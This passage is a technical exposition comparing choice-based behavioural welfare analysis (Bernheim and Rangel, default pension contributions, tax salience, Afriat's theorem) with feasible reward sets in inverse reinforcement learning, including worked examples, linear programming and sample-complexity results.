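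For any fixed number of days, the gap between the bounds closes as β approaches 1, but a longer horizon requires a β closer to 1 for the same gap. The evaluator can also narrow the bounds by removing situations. Bernheim and Rangel consider dropping all trees in which the person decides in stages and keeping those in which they commit to a whole plan at one date. Someone who commits this way, at any date, prefers the larger of two payments due on the same day, so both bounds become 100 in every row. For an ordinary lifetime budget, the best plan is then the one that maximises U₁, which the person would commit to at the start. The justification is coherence, since a decision made in stages does not reflect a single point of view, but this is one of the weaker grounds for removing choices.

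### Default pension contributions

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, estimated such bounds for American workplace pensions. Workers in these plans contribute a default share of their pay unless they choose another rate. The data cover newly eligible employees at a chemical company, an insurer and a food company, each of which changed its default between 1997 and 2003. All three matched contributions of up to 6 per cent of pay, the chemical company at 100 per cent and the other two at 50 per cent.

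The study measures welfare by equivalent variation, the change in income that would be as good or bad for the worker as the policy. Its upper and lower bounds work like CV-A and CV-B. In the baseline, every worker gets their ideal contribution rate without effort, so most values are losses.

A standard model can explain why so many workers stayed at the default only if, assuming a salary of $40,000, the hassle of opting out costs more than $3,200 on average among workers for whom it costs anything. Bernheim and colleagues found this implausible and tried several behavioural explanations, each of which implies different frames and therefore different bounds.

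| Explanation | Choices counted | Gap between the bounds, as a share of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias that workers foresee | All | Mostly below 0.5% |
| Present bias that workers do not foresee | All | Larger, with the upper bound near zero |
| Present bias that workers do not foresee | Only those with future consequences made explicit | Negligible |
| Inattention | All | About 9% |
| Inattention | Only fully attentive choices | None |
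| Anchoring on the default | All | Over 5% for one large change of default |
| Anchoring on the default | Only choices without an anchor | None |

The first row is surprising because workers in that model give the hassle of opting out a hundred times more weight when they face it than when they decide in advance. But the workers who opt out are mostly those for whom the hassle is small, so the weight hardly matters. If workers could commit in advance, many who find it a large hassle would opt out too, and the gap would reach as much as 4 per cent of pay. An option that looks helpful when judged in advance can therefore make the overall welfare judgment less clear.

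An evaluator can sometimes choose a policy even when the gap between the bounds is wide. Under inattention, the two bounds are far apart but rise and fall almost in parallel as the default changes. Both are highest at a default of 6 per cent, the most that employers would match, so an evaluator can recommend that rate without knowing its value in money.

Anchoring is harder to deal with, and it is also the explanation that Bernheim and colleagues find most plausible. It fits the data slightly better and needs an average opt-out cost of only $54. At the chemical company without its matching contributions, raising the default from 0 to 15 per cent changes the upper bound by −0.07 per cent of pay and the lower bound by +0.62 per cent. These changes understate the disagreement between frames, because each bound uses different frames for different workers and the mix changes with the default.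 The same increase costs workers 2.35 per cent of pay if it is judged throughout by the choices they would make with an anchor of zero, but gains them 2.89 per cent if it is judged by the choices they would make with the highest anchor. Choosing the default with the best worst-case value would not help, since the answer depends on an arbitrary choice of baseline.

Removing all choices made under an anchor leaves a single figure for each default. With matching restored, workers at the chemical company lose between 0.52 and 0.91 per cent of pay, depending on the default. They lose only 0.39 per cent of pay more under a default of zero than under the best default. But Bernheim and colleagues observed no choices free of anchors, so they simulated them by setting the anchoring effect in their model to zero. They acknowledge that justifying this would require a better understanding of how anchors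 work.

### Sales taxes and overlooked options

Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, found that demand for 750 products fell by 8 per cent when a grocery store included sales tax in their displayed prices for three weeks. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, describes the study as an application of Bernheim and Rangel's approach. Because the study excludes purchases made without the tax on the label, only one frame remains and the welfare cost of the tax is a single figure. That figure is only as credible as the decision to exclude those purchases.

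Bounds can also coincide and still be wrong, even when no choices are removed. In Patel's model, all consumers have the same preferences, but each ignores goods priced at or above a personal threshold. Suppose everyone values a good at 10, and one consumer ignores it at prices of 5 or more. This consumer buys at 4 and never at 6, like someone who values the good at 5. If the price rises from 4 to 6, their choices imply a loss of 5 − 4 = 1. No choices conflict, so CV-A and CV-B are both 1. In the model, though, the consumer has lost a good worth 10 that used to cost 4, so the loss is 10 − 4 = 6.

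## How the set of consistent reward functions is computed

The feasible reward set, unlike P*, depends on a behaviour model. In the simplest model, the demonstrator (the person whose behaviour the observer records) always acts optimally. The set then contains every reward function under which no other policy does better than the demonstrator's. Ng and Russell characterised this set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

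### From a test to a formula

Take a candidate reward r, and let V(s) be the discounted total that the demonstrator collects under r from state s onwards. If the demonstrator takes action a once in state s and then goes back to their usual policy, they collect r(s, a) + γ·E[V(next state)]. The candidate is feasible if and only if, in every state,

- this total equals V(s) for each action the demonstrator takes, and
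- it is no higher than V(s) for each action the demonstrator never takes.

It is enough to check single deviations. An observer can undo a longer deviation one step at a time, starting from the last. If no single deviation gains anything, undoing each step loses nothing, so the longer deviation can't gain anything either.

This is a test for a candidate that someone already has in hand. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, turned it into a formula that generates every feasible reward. Write A(s, a) for what the demonstrator would lose by taking a once, which is V(s) minus the total above. Rearranging gives

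r(s, a) = −A(s, a)·1{action never taken} + V(s) − γ·E[V(next state)],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the demonstrator never takes a in s, and 0 otherwise. The losses A can be any numbers that are not negative, and the values V can be any numbers at all. Whatever values one picks, the formula yields a reward under which V really is the demonstrator's total and no deviation gains anything.

### A two-state example

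A person is in the hall of a house (s0) or in the kitchen (s1). In each room they can stay or move to the other one, and γ is 0.5. The person starts in the hall, moves to the kitchen and stays there. With V0 and V1 for the values of the two rooms, and A0 and A1 for the losses from staying in the hall and from leaving the kitchen, the formula gives

- r(s0, move) = V0 − 0.5·V1
- r(s1, stay) = 0.5·V1
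- r(s0, stay) = 0.5·V0 − A0
- r(s1, move) = V1 − 0.5·V0 − A1.

Here are four of the infinitely many rewards that fit.

| Reading of the behaviour | V0, V1 | A0, A1 | r(s0, stay) | r(s0, move) | r(s1, stay) | r(s1, move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to everything | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes the kitchen | 1, 2 | 0.3, 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dislikes both rooms, and leaving the kitchen most | −1, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
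| Dislikes breaking a routine | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The zero reward is in the feasible set of every demonstrator in every environment, since it makes all policies equally good. The routine reward, which is 0 for what the demonstrator does and −1 for anything else, also fits any demonstrator. Because it fits regardless of what the actions lead to, it reproduces the behaviour perfectly without explaining it.

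The minus sign before the last term of the formula matters. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) has a plus sign there in its version for tasks with a fixed number of steps. With a plus sign, setting V0 = 1 and everything else to zero would give a reward of 1.5 for each day in the hall, 1 for moving to the kitchen and 0 for staying in the kitchen. Someone who stayed in the hall forever would collect 3 and the demonstrator 1, so the reward would not be feasible. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) restates the same lemma with the minus sign.

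### The shape of the set

The four equations can be solved for V0, V1, A0 and A1, and the only restriction is that A0 and A1 are not negative. So the feasible set is exactly the set of rewards that satisfy two inequalities:

- r(s0, stay) ≤ ½·r(s0, move) + ½·r(s1, stay)
- r(s1, move) ≤ 1½·r(s1, stay) − ½·r(s0, move).

The same inequalities follow from occupancy measures. Starting in the hall, the person has three basic ways to behave:

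| Policy | s0, stay | s0, move | s1, stay | s1, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to the kitchen and stay | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Stay in the hall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep moving back and forth | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The occupancy measure of every other policy, including those that choose at random, is a weighted average of these three. The occupancy measures therefore fill a triangle, with the demonstrator's at one corner. In larger environments they fill a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, whose corners come from policies that do not randomise.

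A policy's value is r·d, so a reward acts as a direction in this space, and the best policy is the point furthest along it. A reward is feasible if no point in the triangle lies further along it than the demonstrator's corner. The set of feasible rewards is called the normal cone at that corner. It is a cone because doubling a feasible reward, or adding two feasible rewards, gives another feasible reward. The zero reward is also feasible because it gives every policy the same value.

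Two edges meet at the demonstrator's corner, and each gives one inequality. Comparing the demonstrator with someone who stays in the hall gives the first inequality above, ½·r(s0, move) + ½·r(s1, stay) ≥ r(s0, stay). Comparing the demonstrator with someone who keeps moving gives the second.

If the demonstrator sometimes stayed in the hall and sometimes left, their behavior would correspond to a point on an edge of the triangle instead of at a corner. The observer would have to conclude that the two actions are equally good, so A0 would be zero. If the demonstrator also sometimes left the kitchen, the point would lie inside the triangle, and the only consistent reward functions would be those that make every point in the triangle equally good.

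### Testing a reward by linear programming

In a larger problem nobody can compare the demonstrator with every corner. With 20 states and 4 actions there are 4²⁰ policies that do not randomise, over a trillion. A linear programme, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, avoids the list. It chooses an occupancy measure d to maximise r·d, subject to two constraints. No entry of d may be negative, and in every state

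the sum of d(s, a) over actions = (1 − γ)·Pr(start in s) + γ × the flow into s from all states and actions.

This takes 80 unknowns and 20 equations. If the maximum equals the demonstrator's own value, the reward is feasible. An observer who knows the demonstrator's action in every state can use an even simpler method, solving for V and checking the inequalities one at a time.

The feasibility constraints are also linear in the reward, so a linear programme can search the set, for instance for the reward that most favours one policy over another. The programme needs an objective to be useful, because a reward of zero always satisfies the constraints (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

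The linear programme and the state-by-state test can give different results when the demonstrator never visits some states. Suppose the person starts in the kitchen and never leaves, and consider a reward of 1 for staying in either room and 0 for moving. Staying in the kitchen earns the most reward possible from that start, so the linear programme accepts the reward. But staying would also be better than moving in the hall, so the reward fails a state-by-state test that assumes the person would leave the hall. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, prefer the more permissive definition, because a record of behaviour contains no evidence about places the person never goes.

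### Which differences between rewards matter

Three kinds of change to a reward preserve every comparison between policies. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number scales the differences in value without reordering the policies. Adding a constant to all rewards shifts every policy's value equally. The third is potential shaping, which produced a rival reward for the commuter and appears in the formula as V(s) − γ·E[V(next state)]. Adding a constant c is the special case where V(s) = c/(1 − γ) for every state. These changes don't matter when comparing policies under one reward at a time with fixed transitions.

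What remains is A. Multiplying the formula by an occupancy measure and adding up gives

value of a policy = (1 − γ)·V(start) − the sum of d(s, a)·A(s, a).

The first term is the same for all policies, so policies differ only in how often they take actions the demonstrator never takes and in how large the penalties for those actions are. The demonstrator's behaviour shows only that these penalties are not negative.

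In the house, staying in the hall forever loses A0 compared with what the demonstrator does, and moving back and forth loses A1/3. If the person likes the kitchen, as in the second row of the table of rewards, these losses are 0.3 and 0.5, so staying in the hall is better. If the person dislikes breaking a routine, they are 1 and 0.33, so moving back and forth is better. As with the commuter's bus pass and bicycle hire, the demonstrator's behaviour does not determine which option is better.

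When A is zero everywhere, the reward is degenerate, meaning that every policy is optimal under it. Requiring each loss to exceed some minimum excludes such rewards, but the observer must then choose the minimum. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli also show that, under this requirement, a tiny error in the estimated transitions can produce a very different set of rewards.

The same problem affects a more natural restriction, letting the reward depend only on the state. In the house example, this would reduce the four-dimensional set to a single condition, r(s1) ≥ r(s0), but the restriction also makes the set much harder to estimate. Suppose a person turns down an even chance of two outcomes in favour of an action that gives the first outcome with probability 0.501. The observer infers that the first outcome is at least as good as the second. If the observer had estimated that probability as 0.499,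 they would infer the opposite. When the reward may also depend on the action, a small change to the action's reward compensates for the error, and the set changes only slightly.

### When the demonstrator's choices are noisy

Under strict optimality, a single slip counts as proof of indifference. Suppose that when the person is in the hall, they move to the kitchen on 80 per cent of days and otherwise stay, and when they are in the kitchen, they stay on 90 per cent of days and otherwise leave. Every action occurs, so every A is zero and all policies are equally good. The observer would conclude that the person has no preferences, even though they spend most days in the kitchen.

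The standard model of noisy choice makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. Under this model the frequencies carry information. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* shows that a reward fits the behaviour if and only if it has the form

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(next state)],

where π(a | s) is the probability with which the demonstrator takes a in s. The unknown loss A has given way to a logarithm that the observer can estimate. Only V is still free, and V does not affect comparisons between policies.

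Under the noisy model, the observer can now rank all three policies in the house. With V set to zero, moving to the kitchen and staying there is worth ½·log 0.8 + ½·log 0.9 = −0.16, moving back and forth is worth −0.92, and staying in the hall is worth log 0.2 = −1.61. Any other V shifts the three numbers equally. Assuming strict optimality instead, the same record produces a three-way tie, and the feasible sets under the two assumptions have no reward in common.

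The ranking depends on how the model interprets the frequencies. The model assumes that the 20 per cent of days in the hall measure how little the person loses by staying there. If those days came from forgetfulness, the loss could be far larger than the model infers. The units also depend on the model, because a person with strong preferences and much noise behaves the same as one with weak preferences and little noise. *Efficient Inference* therefore fixes the amount of noise at 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that data from real people differ observably from data simulated under standard models of this kind.

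### Estimating the set from data

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the demonstrator's policy and the transition probabilities exactly. In practice both are estimates, so the computed set of feasible rewards is an estimate too. To measure its error, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli use a distance between sets that is small only if every reward in the true set has a close neighbour in the estimated set, and vice versa. Both conditions are necessary. If only the first were required, an algorithm could satisfy it by returning all possible rewards, without learning anything.

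The two halves also need different data. Metelli and colleagues showed in 2021 that identifying one action the demonstrator takes in each state is enough for the first half, while the second requires identifying every action the demonstrator takes there. The two requirements are the same if the demonstrator never randomises.

In the most favourable setting, the observer can place the process in any state, try any action and see what follows, and ask the demonstrator what they would do there. For a problem with N states, K actions and H steps, the 2023 paper proves that in the worst case any algorithm needs a number of samples of the order of

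H³·N·K·(N + log(1/δ)) / η²,

where η is the permitted error in the rewards and δ the permitted probability of missing it. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many samples. Once there are many states, so does doubling their number, and going from 10 states to 1,000 takes up to ten thousand times as many.

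Most observers cannot start a process in any state they choose. The algorithm AceIRL, by Lindner and colleagues, has to reach each state by acting in the environment, and it directs its exploration to where the reward is most uncertain. In the worst case, it needs about as many samples as a comparable algorithm that can start in any state.

More often the observer has only a fixed log. Suppose the log from the house shows the person only moving to the kitchen and staying there, so the observer doesn't know what the untried action in the hall does. A candidate reward gives 0 for moving and 1 for staying in the kitchen, which makes V0 = 1 and V1 = 2. If the untried action leads to the kitchen, its reward can be at most 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0. If it leaves the person in the hall, its reward can be at most 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A value of 0 or less therefore fits whatever the action does, and a value above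 0.5 never fits. Whether a value in between fits depends on what the action does, which more data from the same source would not reveal.

Lazzati and colleagues handle this by reporting bounds, as Manski does for missing survey answers. The bounds are two sets of rewards: a smaller one containing only rewards that are certainly feasible, and a larger one containing every reward that might be feasible. Their algorithm, PIRLO, estimates both sets from a finite log so that, with high probability, the true feasible set lies between them.

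Noisy choice makes estimation easier if the model is right. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded demonstrations, even if the demonstrations do not cover every state. Their error measure gives little weight to differences that hardly affect behaviour. If the model is wrong, the estimate still converges to the best-fitting reward in the class, but that may not be the person's own reward.

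### Why large problems defeat the feasible set

A car's cameras can produce more distinct states than anyone could visit. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this by assuming structure, for example that rewards and transitions are linear in a modest number of features. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that this structure is not enough to estimate the feasible set efficiently when the number of states is large.

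The proof uses a family of one-step problems in which the demonstrator faces one of N situations and chooses between two actions. Action a₁ gives reward θ in every situation and a₂ gives 0, where θ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. If the demonstrator takes a₁ in every situation, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If they take a₂ in one situation and a₁ in the rest, the two actions must be equally good, so θ must be 0. An algorithm that has seen a₁ in all but one situation can't determine whether the feasible set is [0, 1] or {0}, so it needs at least N queries to the demonstrator.

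The obstacle to efficient computation is that the features do not constrain the demonstrator's behaviour. An efficient algorithm would exist if the observer knew what the demonstrator does in every state. The same lower bound applies even if the demonstrator is allowed to be imperfect, with a shortfall within a known range.

### Reward compatibility

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that a reward function is either in the feasible set or not. Their example is a person who can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup and eats the muffin.

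| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Shortfall of eating the muffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| r₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither reward is feasible, because both make cake the best choice. But r₁ nearly explains the choice of the muffin, while r₂ does not explain it at all. Scoring each reward by the demonstrator's shortfall under it, which is the best achievable value minus the value the demonstrator achieves, captures this difference. The feasible set consists of the rewards with a score of zero, and an observer can enlarge it by accepting all rewards with scores up to some threshold.

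In the family of problems where the feasible set failed, one unexpected choice now has little effect. If a million situations are equally likely and the demonstrator takes a₂ in one of them, a reward with θ = 1 has a shortfall of one millionth. An observer who misses that situation gets the score wrong by a negligible amount.

The CATY-IRL algorithm checks one candidate reward at a time, because the set of consistent rewards is infinite and cannot be listed. It first explores the environment enough to estimate the best achievable value for any reward proposed later. For each candidate, it estimates the demonstrator's value by averaging the reward over the recorded behaviour, subtracts this from the best achievable value, and accepts the candidate if the difference is within the threshold. When the environment is linear in d features, the exploration needed grows with d² and does not depend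 on the number of states. If the estimated differences are accurate to within 0.01, lowering the threshold by 0.01 excludes every reward that is not compatible enough, and raising it by 0.01 includes every reward that is.

The score measures only how well a reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour. A third reward that gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the soup and 0 to the cake has the same score as r₁, although a machine that maximised it would serve soup instead of cake. Lazzati and colleagues accept this because watching someone eat a muffin provides no evidence about how they rank the other two.

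The scale of a reward doesn't affect whether it belongs to the feasible set, but it does affect the score. Dividing r₂ by 100 gives 0 to the muffin, 0.01 to the cake and 0 to the soup. The shortfall is then 0.01, the same as for r₁, even though the muffin still gets the same reward as the soup and less than the cake. Any reward passes any positive threshold if it is scaled down enough, so a threshold separates good explanations from bad ones only if the observer fixes the scale first.

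## Where agreement among rewards matches agreement among choices

Two rewards in the same feasible set can order two policies in opposite ways. In the house, some feasible rewards rank staying in the hall above moving back and forth, and others rank it below. A cautious observer can use the unanimity ranking, which puts one policy above another only if every reward in the set does. The scale of a reward is a problem for shortfall scores, but it does not affect this ranking.

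Because every feasible set contains the zero reward, no policy can be strictly better than another under every feasible reward. The useful relation is therefore "at least as good under every feasible reward". Two policies tie if this relation holds in both directions and are unranked if it holds in neither.

The relation is transitive for any set of rewards. If π scores at least as high as π′ under every reward, and π′ at least as high as π″, then π scores at least as high as π″ under every reward. Adding rewards to the set leaves the ranked pairs the same or reduces them, because a ranking must hold under every reward in the set.

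### Afriat's theorem

Economists had a way to compute a set of utility functions decades before computer scientists had feasible reward sets. In 1967 Sydney Afriat asked when a finite list of purchases, at known prices, could come from someone maximising a utility function that increases with the amounts consumed. For any two purchases s and k, his condition is

φ_s ≤ φ_k + λ_k × (cost of basket s at prices k − cost of basket k at prices k).

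Here φ is the utility of a basket, and λ_k is a positive number, roughly the value of an extra unit of money at the time of purchase k. If basket s would have cost no more than basket k, the shopper could have bought it instead, and the inequality implies that φ_s is no greater than φ_k.

Afriat's theorem says that an increasing utility function explains the purchases if and only if some numbers φ and λ satisfy all these inequalities. Every solution also supplies a utility function. For any basket x, including baskets the shopper never bought, its value is the smallest, over all purchases k, of

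φ_k + λ_k × (cost of x at prices k − cost of basket k at prices k).

Suppose a coffee costs 2 and a tea costs 1, and a shopper spends 9 on one coffee and seven teas. The next week the prices swap and the shopper spends 9 on seven coffees and one tea. Each basket would have cost 15 in the other week, so each inequality allows the other basket to be better by up to 6λ. If both λs are 1, the difference between the two utilities can be anything from −6 to 6, so the shopper may prefer either basket or neither. For the inconsistent shopper in the first example of revealed preference, each rejected basket cost 6 when the shopper spent 9, so each basket would need a lower utility than the other. No numbers satisfy both inequalities, so the set of utility functions is empty.

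Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents the theorem as an inverse reinforcement learning method that produces "set-valued estimates" of utility. A single best estimate would mean little, because any increasing transformation of a utility function explains the same purchases. With N purchases, a linear programme with 2N unknowns and about N² inequalities finds a solution or shows that none exists. Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, use the same test to check whether an enemy radar is optimising anything, with a drone's manoeuvres serving as prices and the radar's settings as purchases.

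Purchases can fail the test only because Afriat requires utility to increase with consumption. Without this kind of requirement, a constant utility function would explain any purchases. Inverse reinforcement learning usually has no comparable requirement, so one demonstrator's feasible set always contains the constant rewards and can never show that the demonstrator was not optimising. Krishnamurthy counts the ability to detect non-optimising behaviour among the advantages of revealed preference.

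### Comparing baskets that nobody chose

Afriat's inequalities describe a set of utility functions, and an evaluator may want to know which conclusions hold for all of them. Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, answer this without listing the functions. They consider only utility functions that are increasing and concave, meaning that a mixture of baskets is worth at least the average of its parts' values. For a single shopper, this restriction does not worsen the fit, since Afriat's construction always produces a concave function.

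In their terms, basket x strictly bests basket y if x is a weighted average of baskets that the purchases reveal to be at least as good as y, with at least one of them strictly better. Their Theorem 1 states that x strictly bests y if and only if every increasing, concave utility function consistent with the purchases ranks x above y.

The coffee and tea shopper never bought three coffees and five teas, and could not have afforded them in either week. They also never bought four coffees and no tea, although that would have cost only 8 in the first week and 4 in the second. Both baskets they did buy are therefore strictly better than four coffees. Two thirds of the first basket plus one third of the second makes three coffees and five teas, so every consistent concave utility function ranks that basket above four coffees.

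Concavity directly implies that strict besting is sufficient. The proof that it is necessary uses linear programming duality, the result that when a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them is a contradiction. If every consistent utility function ranks x above y, then there are no prices at which the shopper could buy x without contradicting the earlier purchases or revealing x to be better than y. The weights in the resulting contradiction are those of the average in the definition of besting.

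Chambers and Echenique extend the match to groups. An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if no other division of the same goods makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They prove that an allocation is efficient for some increasing, concave utility functions consistent with everyone's purchases if and only if no other allocation, using no more of any good, gives each person a basket that bests their current one, strictly so for at least one person. A planner can therefore get the same answer by searching through all the utility functions or by using the incomplete relation alone.

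The equivalence holds for one allocation at a time. In one example, two people share coffee and tea (the original doesn't name the goods). The first person has made no purchases. The second person's purchases show that this person would gain by trading one of four teas for a coffee, or one of four coffees for a tea. Suppose the first person has one coffee and the second has four teas. If this allocation is efficient, the first person must prefer a coffee to a tea, since otherwise a swap would help the second person without hurting the first. If instead the first person has one tea and the second has four coffees, the allocation is efficient only if the first person prefers a tea to a coffee. Each allocation passes the test on its own, but no single pair of utility functions makes both efficient.

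### Several preferences in one person

All the functions in Afriat's set are candidates for one unknown utility function. Green and Hojman (2007), in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, instead explain choices, including irrational ones, as a compromise among conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time. Several collections of preferences can usually explain the same choices, so Green and Hojman characterise all of them and use them to bound changes in welfare. One option is better for the person than another when all the preferences behind the compromise rank it higher.

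Bernheim and Rangel object that this approach does not generally agree with standard welfare analysis, even when the person's choices satisfy all the usual axioms. This could happen if the compromise is a majority vote. Someone who always chooses a over b, and b over c, may have one preference with that order, or three preferences, two with that order and one that puts b above a. The choices are the same in both cases, but in the second the preferences disagree about a and b, so unanimity does not rank them even though the person always chooses a over b.

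Bernheim and Rangel's own relation, P*, is sometimes a unanimity ranking too, but its utility functions come directly from choices under each frame. If the person maximises a utility function u_d under each frame d, and every frame occurs with every option set, then by their Theorem 3, x P* y holds exactly when u_d(x) > u_d(y) for every d. If all the functions rank x above y, the person never chooses y when x is available. Conversely, if x P* y holds, the person rejects y when offered only x and y, and the second condition guarantees that this offer occurs under every frame. A consistent person has the same ranking under every frame, so P* reproduces it and the objection to Green and Hojman does not apply.

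Economists had already used this kind of ranking for people whose preferences change over time, treating the person at each date as a separate self. Theorem 3 justifies the ranking in some cases without assuming that the brain contains several decision-makers. One such case is the bus rider whose demand depends on an arbitrary anchor. For this rider, the evaluator needs to check only the lowest and highest anchors.

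The theorem does not cover the standard model of present bias. In that model, a person at a later date can no longer choose what to consume earlier, so not every frame occurs with every option set. When the second condition fails, P* may rank pairs on which the utility functions disagree. Suppose a commuter prefers the bicycle to the bus and the bus to a taxi in the evening, and chooses from every possible set of the three. In the morning the commuter prefers the taxi to the bus and the bus to the bicycle, but a taxi is always waiting, so the commuter always takes it. The commuter therefore never chooses the bus at either time when the bicycle is available, and P* ranks the bicycle above the bus, although the morning preference is the opposite.

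### Union and intersection

Suppose both conditions of Theorem 3 hold and there are two frames. The person ranks a above b above c under the first frame and b above a above c under the second. The following comparison is derived from the definitions of P* and the feasible set and is not a published theorem.

The rewards that fit the first frame satisfy r(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(c), and those that fit the second satisfy r(b) ≥ r(a) ≥ r(c). P* corresponds to unanimity over the union of the two sets, apart from the ties the weak inequalities allow. Every reward in either set ranks c last, possibly tied, but the order of a and b differs between the sets.

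Inverse reinforcement learning with several demonstrators instead keeps only the rewards that fit all of them. Kim and colleagues compute a feasible set for each demonstrator and take the intersection. If we treat the two frames as two demonstrators, the intersection contains the rewards with r(a) = r(b) ≥ r(c).

| Pair | Unanimity over the union | Unanimity over the intersection |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | a at least as good | a at least as good |
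| b and c | b at least as good | b at least as good |
| a and b | Unranked | Equally good |

The last row matters when the options have different costs. If b is slightly cheaper to provide than a and the two are equally good, a planner should provide b. But if they are unranked, providing b instead of a may harm the person a great deal, since one reward that fits the first frame gives 100 to a and 1 to b.

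Intersecting the sets of rewards is right if all the behaviour comes from one reward. If two drivers want the same thing but start from different places, a reward that fails to explain one driver's behaviour can't be the one they share. Bernheim and Rangel assume no common objective, and declaring a and b equal would replace the person's conflicting choices with a judgement the person never made under either frame.

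An observer may take the intersection without intending to. Suppose a log omits the frame and shows the person choosing a from all three options on half the days and b on the other half. This looks like a randomising policy, which is optimal under a reward only if a and b both have the highest value. The rewards that meet this condition are exactly those that explain both choices when each is considered separately. An observer who wants to treat conflict as P* does therefore has to record the frame and keep a separate log for each one.

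### More evidence, opposite effects

When an evaluator adds choice situations to the welfare-relevant domain, P* ranks the same pairs or fewer. With only the first frame in the domain, P* ranks a above b. Adding the second frame removes that ranking.

The feasible set also shrinks or stays the same as evidence arrives, but a smaller set of rewards ranks more pairs. If an observer knows only that the person chooses a from all three options, b and c are unranked. Seeing the person choose b over c rules out every reward that puts c above b, so the pair becomes ranked. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks in this way as demonstrators are added, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that even imperfect demonstrators can shrink it significantly.

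A result by Kim and colleagues implies that, when all demonstrators act optimally under a shared reward, the set strictly shrinks whenever a new demonstrator takes an action that no earlier demonstrator took in the same state. A reward that is 1 for every state-action pair already in the record and 0 elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal, because they always earn 1, the maximum. The new demonstrator sometimes earns 0, so this reward drops out of the set.

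P* and the feasible set respond differently because they treat missing evidence differently. P* ranks x above y until someone observes a choice of y with x available, so a choice that nobody can make never counts against a ranking. The feasible set keeps every reward that no behaviour has excluded, so the rewards that block a ranking remain when evidence is missing.

Preferences about the past illustrate the difference. With present bias, counting only commitments to a whole spending plan made the judgement at the first date decisive. Someone who wishes at 60 that they had spent less at 30 can no longer choose to, so no choice at 60 can contradict the earlier one. But an observer who kept every attitude the 60-year-old might have towards the past, and required all of them to agree, could not rank any two plans that differ in spending at 30.

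### When no single reward fits

In the worked example where P* is not transitive, the choices between pairs run in a circle. A single reward that explains them must satisfy

r(a) ≥ r(b) ≥ r(c) ≥ r(a),

so it must be constant. Unanimity over the constant rewards makes all three options equal, which throws away the two rankings in P*, a above b and b above c, that none of the person's choices contradict.

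If the observer assumes instead that the chosen option always has a strictly higher reward than the alternatives, the inequalities become strict and no reward satisfies them. An empty set is even more dangerous than a set of constants, because any statement about "every reward in the set" is trivially true. A program that checks unanimity would report both that a is better than b and that b is better than a, so it has to check first that the set is not empty. Allowing each choice to fall a little short of the best would keep more rewards in the set.

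No set of rewards, even one that does not fit all the choices, can produce the same ranking as P* in this example, because unanimity is always transitive and P* here is not. A unanimity ranking that puts a above b and b above c must also put a above c, which overrules the person's choice of c from {a, c}. When P* is transitive and the list of options is finite, a suitable set does exist. A transitive ranking without cycles can always be extended to a complete one, and any two options that it leaves unranked can go in either order. Taking one reward function for each of these complete rankings gives a set whose strict unanimity ranking is P*. This result is also derived here, not quoted.

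Even when no set of rewards reproduces P*, a planner can follow it, because, as Schenone notes, it still has well-defined best options.

### What one demonstration ranks

Using P* requires knowing what the person would choose from every finite set of options. With only one choice situation, P* can rank two options each above the other. Suppose the person chooses a from {a, b, c} and the evaluator knows nothing else. In this data, the person never chooses c when b is available, so b P* c, and never chooses b when c is available, so c P* b.

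A feasible set has no such problem. One demonstration is enough to define it, and linear duality shows exactly which policies it ranks. The result below is derived from the description of the feasible set as a normal cone and is not a theorem taken from the papers above.

Let d_E be the occupancy measure of an optimal demonstrator, and let d_π and d_π′ be those of two other policies. A reward r is feasible if r·(d_E − d) ≥ 0 for the occupancy measure d of every policy. The claim is that every feasible reward makes π at least as good as π′ if and only if d_π − d_π′ lies in the cone generated by the differences d_E − d, which is the set of all their nonnegative weighted sums.

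One direction is immediate. If d_π − d_π′ is such a sum, then for every feasible r, r·(d_π − d_π′) is a sum of nonnegative terms, so π is worth at least as much as π′.

For the other direction, suppose d_π − d_π′ lies outside the cone. The space of occupancy measures has finitely many corners, so the cone has flat sides, and a plane through its tip separates it from d_π − d_π′. Let r be a vector perpendicular to this plane, pointing to the cone's side. Then r·(d_E − d) ≥ 0 for the occupancy measure d of every policy, so r is feasible. But r·(d_π − d_π′) < 0, so π is worse than π′ under r, which contradicts the ranking.

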